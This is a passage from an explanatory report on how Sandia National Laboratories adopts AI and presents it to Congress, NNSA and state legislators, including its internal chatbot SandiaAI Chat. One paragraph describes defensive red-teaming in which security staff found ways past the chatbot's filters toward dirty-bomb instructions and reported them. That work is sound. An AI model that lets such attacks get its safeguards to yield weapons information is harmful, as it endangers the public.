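The two statements are compatible as long as staff know which kind of work they are doing. That distinction is missing from Jackson's remark, as the newspaper printed it, and from the other published comments from the summit. Managers under pressure to deliver could easily apply the remark to a decision that needs more caution. Nenoff has said that staff need "top cover" from management when they bring AI into mission work. Such support could encourage useful experiments, but it would be safer if managers also protected engineers who refuse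 to rely on a model.

### SandiaAI Chat

The clearest evidence of adoption is SandiaAI Chat, Sandia's internal chatbot. Employees had asked for AI tools, but exposing sensitive data was a concern. Michael Vigil, a project manager, told the Albuquerque Journal that Sandia's leaders then asked for "a private ChatGPT-like system" (*'A private ChatGPT-like system'*). The order came from "the top of the Labs" while Peery was director.

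Work began in late October 2023. Developers built the system in 27 business days, tested it for six months and released it in early May 2024, according to Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat* (2025). It runs an OpenAI model in Sandia's own section of Microsoft's cloud. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft can see the questions or answers, and the model does not learn from them. Employees can therefore use it for sensitive but unclassified work.

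The team followed a federal framework for managing AI risks, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It ran four rounds of tests to make sure the system could handle 20,000 users. Security staff attacked the system and tried to make it explain how to build a dirty bomb. They found a few ways around the filters and reported them to Microsoft. The NNSA office that oversees Sandia approved the system within two weeks.

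McGill left out this kind of detail when she called the chatbot "isolated". The published tests cover secrecy, capacity and misuse, but they do not show how often the answers are right. "Most people believe what generative AI tells them, and that's bad," Vigil told Sandia Lab News in October 2025. At the time, his team was testing a version that answers questions about Sandia's rules with links to the official policy, so that users can check the answers. In the same issue, a human resources specialist said the chatbot had sorted more than 400 comments into themes but counted several twice, an error she caught by checking the results.

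Employees asked the chatbot more than 106,000 questions in its first month, according to Microsoft's *Sandia saves employees countless hours a month* (2025). By October 2025 it had had more than 15,200 users, with an average of 5,600 a week. They had made nearly four million inquiries, or about ten a week for each active user. Many people who tried it do not use it every week.

Sandia's estimate of the time its chatbot saves is rough. Brian Post, its deputy chief data officer, said that an ordinary web search takes about three minutes and the chatbot answers almost instantly. If each of the four million inquiries had saved three minutes, the total would be 200,000 hours. The true total could be much lower, because some questions do not replace a search and careful users spend time checking the answers. The savings could also be larger for tasks such as writing code. In early 2025 Sandia planned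 to study its usage data, which could give a more reliable estimate, but it does not appear to have published any results.

### The staff poll and the problem of scale

In August 2025 Sandia asked its workforce a single question on how they felt about using AI at work. Of the 8,573 people who responded, 79 percent saw at least some benefit.

About half of the 16,695 people Sandia then employed responded to the poll. That is a large response, but taking part was voluntary, and those who answered may have had stronger views than those who did not. If every employee who did not respond saw no benefit, the share for the whole staff would be about 41 percent. If all of them saw some, it would be 89 percent. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but it cannot be determined from the poll. Someone who uses the chatbot to tidy up emails could also report "at least some benefit" and still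 not want AI used in weapons work. The poll is good evidence that AI is not widely unpopular at Sandia, but it provides little evidence about whether employees trust it in engineering.

Sandia Lab News asked several of the laboratory's AI leaders about the result. Siva Rajamanickam, who contributed to the 2023 strategy, wanted the number to be 100 percent. He imagined a designer leaving a team of AI agents to generate and evaluate designs over a weekend. The designer would remain in the loop by choosing among the designs the agents had decided to present.

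Turner was less impressed and would rather have known how many people could testify to "transformational impacts from AI". He had seen early excitement fade as staff learned how hard such results are to achieve, and said that many pilot projects make progress but "struggle to scale when the pilot is over". A pilot can depend on a few enthusiasts and carefully prepared data, while routine use needs maintenance, training and approval across many teams. Turner hoped that the Genesis Mission would supply the models and computing platform for routine use. He also wanted Sandia to favour projects that pay for themselves over merely interesting ones.

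His caution deserves more weight than the poll because he leads the effort to spread AI through Sandia's weapons work and has good reason to want it to succeed. A month later, Nenoff told the summit that Sandia was producing "astonishing results". They may both be right if those results come from pilots. In May 2026, Sandia advertised for someone to lead a team that will prototype, deploy and scale AI tools in nuclear deterrence. Sandia does not appear to have published how many of its pilots have become part of routine work.

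## What Sandia tells Congress, NNSA and other officials

Turner was counting on the Genesis Mission for the models and computers that would move Sandia's AI beyond the pilot stage. Such programmes depend on money from Congress. Jennifer Gaudioso gave Sandia's most detailed public explanation of AI to Congress on 4 June 2024, before the mission existed, when she addressed the Joint Economic Committee. She directed Sandia's computing research centre, not the whole laboratory, and sat on the laboratory's AI board.

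### The case for the national laboratories

Gaudioso argued that the Department of Energy's laboratories have the data, computers and scientists to do a kind of AI work that technology companies do not. Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from the internet, but she wanted to train models on physics and chemistry measurements, so that a chemist could have the equivalent of a student intern who knew the whole literature. In the Joint Economic Committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance* (2024), she said most of the laboratories' scientific data is public, but their scientists know how to interpret it and prepare it for AI. She also proposed training "closed" models on Sandia's secret data from designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic vehicles, to shorten the time it takes to design a weapon.

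Her argument about data is weaker than it sounds. Companies can also train on the public data, so the laboratories' advantage with that data is mainly having people who understand it. Only the government has the secret data, but the 2023 strategy for AI in nuclear weapons work warned that it is scarce.

Gaudioso (2024) used history to support the argument about computers in her written statement, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*. She wrote that the weapons laboratories had about ten years to replace nuclear tests with simulation. They worked with manufacturers to get the machines they needed, and some of those machines changed the industry. A former head of the supercomputer company Cray said that Red Storm, which the company developed with Sandia, "saved Cray". Sandia later built a large computer called Astra from ARM processors,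 the type found in smartphones, and Nvidia now uses ARM designs in some of its AI chips.

She gave the committee one new result, from the three weapons laboratories' work with Cerebras Systems, which makes an AI chip from an entire silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many small chips. On this hardware, the laboratories simulated the movement of atoms 179 times faster than the world's leading supercomputer could. The speedup is impressive and shows that they are good at using unusual hardware. But the calculation was an ordinary physics simulation, so it is weak evidence of whether they can build better AI models.

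Gaudioso also told the committee that the laboratories "can and should contribute" to AI at the frontier. Sandia has since relied on industry for general-purpose models. Its chatbot and the shared model on the Venado supercomputer both come from OpenAI. This is consistent with her written statement that Sandia chooses its AI research partly by asking where companies are unlikely to supply the tools. That test favours specialised scientific models over a competitor to ChatGPT.

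### What she asked for

Gaudioso supported Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), an initiative the Department of Energy had announced a few weeks earlier, but she did not ask for a sum of money or for votes on a bill. The laboratories would train and test large scientific models under FASST, develop new computing platforms with companies, and prepare data for training. Gaudioso also described a planned New Mexico AI Consortium, in which Sandia and Los Alamos would share research, training and computers with the state's universities and with companies.

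She was describing what the laboratories could do, which kept her within the limits on what a federal contractor may tell Congress. The committee's chairman, Martin Heinrich, represents New Mexico in the Senate, and his questions let her say more about the value of the laboratories' data and scientists. FedScoop's *National lab official highlights role of government datasets in AI work* called her "a top federal official", although she was an employee of the company that runs Sandia.

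She also told the committee that she had put her written testimony into SandiaAI Chat, then a month old, to make it less technical. She said the tool was "great" for a first draft and for editing.

### What she said about risk

Gaudioso was more open about the limits of AI than McGill was at her press conference eleven months later. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked her about regulating AI according to risk, Gaudioso said researchers were "still in the early stages" of understanding what makes a model trustworthy. They need to know, for example, when a model's answers are within the range of its data and where it stops being reliable. She wanted policy to take account of how well researchers understand this at any given time.

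That is hard to reconcile with a general assurance that the risks are manageable, unless Sandia made much progress in between. It is much more consistent with the caution of the 2023 strategy. Her written statement lists "AI Security & Reliability" first among six areas of work, ahead of scientific machine learning and generative AI.

She was more optimistic about the problem of false answers. A language model predicts what should come next from what it has learned, and she said that scientists could constrain those predictions with physics and chemistry. Such constraints do remove some errors, since a model that has to conserve energy cannot output a process that creates it from nothing. But many wrong answers are physically possible, and a model could satisfy every law it has been given and still predict the wrong strength for a new alloy.

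*Science at the speed of AI*, the hearing report in Sandia's staff newspaper, Sandia Lab News, quotes her saying that the laboratories are developing "reliable and trustworthy" AI. Neither that article nor FedScoop's report includes her remark about the early stages.

### Peery, McGill and the congressional record

Web searches found no congressional testimony by Peery or McGill from 2020 to 2026, on AI or any other subject. The searches may have missed a hearing or written answers to a committee's questions, and classified briefings leave no public transcript.

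Paul Hommert, then Sandia's director, testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2014 about the budget and how NNSA governs its laboratories. The heads of the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore (Budil, 2025) and Los Alamos (Mason, 2025), prepared statements and testified for a House science subcommittee hearing on 12 February 2025. Peery was still Sandia's director then, but no statement by him for that hearing appears to be public.

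Committees decide whom to invite, so this need not reflect a choice by Peery or McGill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the Department of Energy’s atomic energy defense activities* lists NNSA's deputy administrator for defence programmes among the witnesses for an April 2026 hearing on nuclear weapons programmes. Members of Congress usually hear about the agency's plans from its own officials first.

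### What NNSA tells Congress

Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, presented the agency's 2027 budget request to a House subcommittee on 22 April 2026. AI takes up very little of his twelve-page statement. Williams (2026) wrote that NNSA would use its supercomputers to take advantage of the Genesis Mission to speed up the discovery and manufacture of new materials and weapon designs. He also mentioned AI tools as part of modernising the agency's computer networks, and technical assessments of AI by its counterterrorism office.

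He asked for $910 million for the supercomputing programme and $935 million for information technology and cybersecurity. Both figures cover much more than AI. He did not say how much of either was for AI, so the subcommittee could not tell from his statement what NNSA planned to spend on it, at Sandia or elsewhere.

The statement mentions Sandia mostly for its construction projects. Williams requested $140 million for a building where the laboratory will develop and make power sources for weapons, and $51 million towards a new clean room and equipment for radiation-hardened chips. The chips are made in the decaying plant that Peery complained about in 2024. Sandia is also due to join a programme of defences against drones. Williams did not mention the laboratory in connection with AI.

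His "highest priority" was to restore the capacity to produce plutonium cores, explosives and other parts, after what he called embarrassing delays and cost overruns. In the statement, he described AI as one way to work faster, but did not say how NNSA checks an AI model or which decisions it would make without AI.

Williams briefly addressed that two months later, when NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, the test vehicle that its laboratories had designed with AI. He said the new method kept "human judgment firmly at the center". This resembles the 2023 strategy's human in the loop, but he did not explain what the humans had checked. Sandia worked on the vehicle with Los Alamos, Livermore and the agency's Kansas City plant, and in May they dropped it from 32,000 feet in two successful flight tests over Utah.

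According to NNSA, the vehicle was 15 times cheaper than one made by traditional manufacturing and took a seventh of the time. The agency did not describe the comparison vehicle or separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing, which could account for much of the saving.

### The AI+ Expo and competition with China

Sandia's staff also make their case to officials in person. In June 2025 they gave two demonstrations and a talk at the AI+ Expo, a large public conference in Washington on AI and national security. "We are a key player in this space," Caylin Howard, chief of staff to Sandia's AI board, told the laboratory's newspaper. She said elected officials, their staff and government agencies were turning to Sandia and its partner laboratories for advice on AI.

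Howard gave no example of an official who had taken the advice or a decision that it had changed. Her colleague Anthony Garland, who spoke about using AI to find defects in 3D-printed parts, had expected more people to visit the Department of Energy's exhibit, which was the largest at the event and included all 17 national laboratories. He thought people did not understand what the department does, "especially for AI". Attendance is weak evidence of whether officials want technical advice, because they can ask for a briefing instead. According to Sandia Lab News' *Government embraces AI for national security, guided by Sandia expertise*, a military representative did want to collaborate on a system like the one in Nathan Brown's demonstration, in which engineers use plain English to prepare computer models of parts for simulation.

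Garland also said that "everything was about competition with China", but he was describing the conference, not stating Sandia's position. At the 2024 hearing, another witness and a senator warned about China at length, while Gaudioso spoke of American competitiveness without naming a rival. Williams did name China in his testimony, but as a nuclear power that could have more than a thousand warheads by 2030.

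In January 2026, Kenny Evans, who studies science and technology policy at Rice University, objected to this way of thinking in the Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia Labs is ‘well positioned’ for Trump’s Genesis Mission*. He did not think that science between the United States and China was "zero sum", though he acknowledged that many people see AI as a great-power contest with a winner and a loser. He called the two countries' scientific relationship "immensely fruitful" and said that looking at it solely in terms of economic and national security could be dangerous, because doing so hides what Americans lose by not cooperating.

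Evans's argument is strong where the work is open. If Chinese scientists help to improve a model of clouds, American forecasters can use it too. Sandia worked with a German research centre to develop an award-winning AI tool for calculating the properties of materials, and made it available to everyone. But Germany is an ally, and a tool for designing materials could also help a rival's weapons programme. Cooperation with China is not realistic for the closed models that Gaudioso proposed. The difficult cases lie between open work and closed models, and the word "race" is not much help in deciding them.

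### Sandia's part in the Genesis Mission

When the Genesis Mission began, Sandia described its contribution in broad terms. Sandia Lab News' *DOE launches Genesis Mission to transform American science and innovation* lists uses of AI from monitoring the electricity grid to checking the stockpile, and promises "deterrence on demand" without explaining the phrase.

Kevin Dixon was more specific about what AI could do. He directs Sandia's Applied Information Sciences Center and was leading its work on the mission in January 2026. In the same article as Evans, he called AI a "force multiplier" but added that "AI can't solve it for you". He said it could help researchers design experiments so that they spend less time on ideas that lead nowhere. This is a more modest hope than Gaudioso's in 2024, when she expected AI to make connections that "no human is ever going to make". It is also easier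 to check, since a laboratory can count the experiments it needs with and without AI.

Dixon said his team was delivering results to the department every quarter. The Journal could not report how much money Sandia was getting for the work.

In July 2026 the department chose Sandia to lead six Genesis projects and join 17 others. Horwath described the mission as a $5 billion programme. The six projects Sandia leads include:

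- **Critical minerals.** An AI system combines drilling, geophysical and chemical data to map mineral deposits while the drill is still running.
- **Fusion.** Researchers use digital twins to develop materials that can withstand the heat and radiation inside a fusion machine.
- **Scientific reasoning.** A model called Agent Bayes helps scientists design experiments and weigh competing theories against the evidence.
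- **Flows.** A model that respects the laws of physics simulates wind, combustion and airborne particles, and estimates its own uncertainty.

The other two concern clouds and underground energy systems. Of the 17 partner projects, 16 are in the mission's first phase, in which teams try a method and test whether AI speeds up the research. The remaining one is a larger, second-phase project on designing and licensing nuclear power plants.

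None of the six is about nuclear weapons, although the stockpile is one of the mission's stated concerns. NNSA funds its own AI projects for Sandia's weapons engineers, so the omission doesn't mean they are using less AI. Some of the Genesis work could also be useful to them, such as estimating a model's uncertainty, which matters for their surrogate models.

McGill said the awards reflected the breadth of Sandia's mission. Its researchers would work with other laboratories, companies and universities to "accelerate discovery and develop new capabilities in service to the nation", according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Her statement is positive and general, with no mention of a rival country or a "Manhattan Project moment". Gaudioso, who by then was Sandia's programme manager for the mission, said that combining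 AI with the laboratory's expertise makes research "more powerful, efficient and reliable". The first-phase teams are supposed to find out whether it does.

### What New Mexico legislators hear

Sandia's leaders also report regularly to the state legislature, as Peery (2021) and Peery (2023) did. McGill addressed its science and technology committee in August 2025, three months after telling reporters that Sandia was "really leaning into AI". She talked about nuclear deterrence, ageing buildings, more than $1.8 billion in payments for labour in New Mexico and an average salary of about $145,000. Citizen Portal's account of the meeting, *Sandia director says lab growing job and small‑business impact* (2025), mentions AI once, as a way to make the electricity grid more resilient. An AI system wrote the account from a recording, so it may have missed other remarks.

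The slides that David Gibson, the deputy director, brought to legislators on 9 September 2026 also give little space to AI. The words "Artificial Intelligence" appear on one of the 18 slides, next to "Quantum Computing", under a heading about emerging technologies. Most of the rest cover spending, construction, jobs, internships and charity. Gibson reported that small businesses in New Mexico had received $464 million in subcontracts, and that Sandia was designing a $2.8 billion complex for testing weapon parts against radiation. He may have said more about AI aloud than is on the slide.

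Gibson's slides differ from Gaudioso's testimony mostly because their audience is state legislators, who do not set Sandia's AI budget but care whether the lab hires and buys locally. The legislators also control some programmes that Sandia takes part in, including one that helps New Mexico businesses get their inventions ready for the market. That programme will expire in 2027 unless the legislature acts, according to Gibson's slides.
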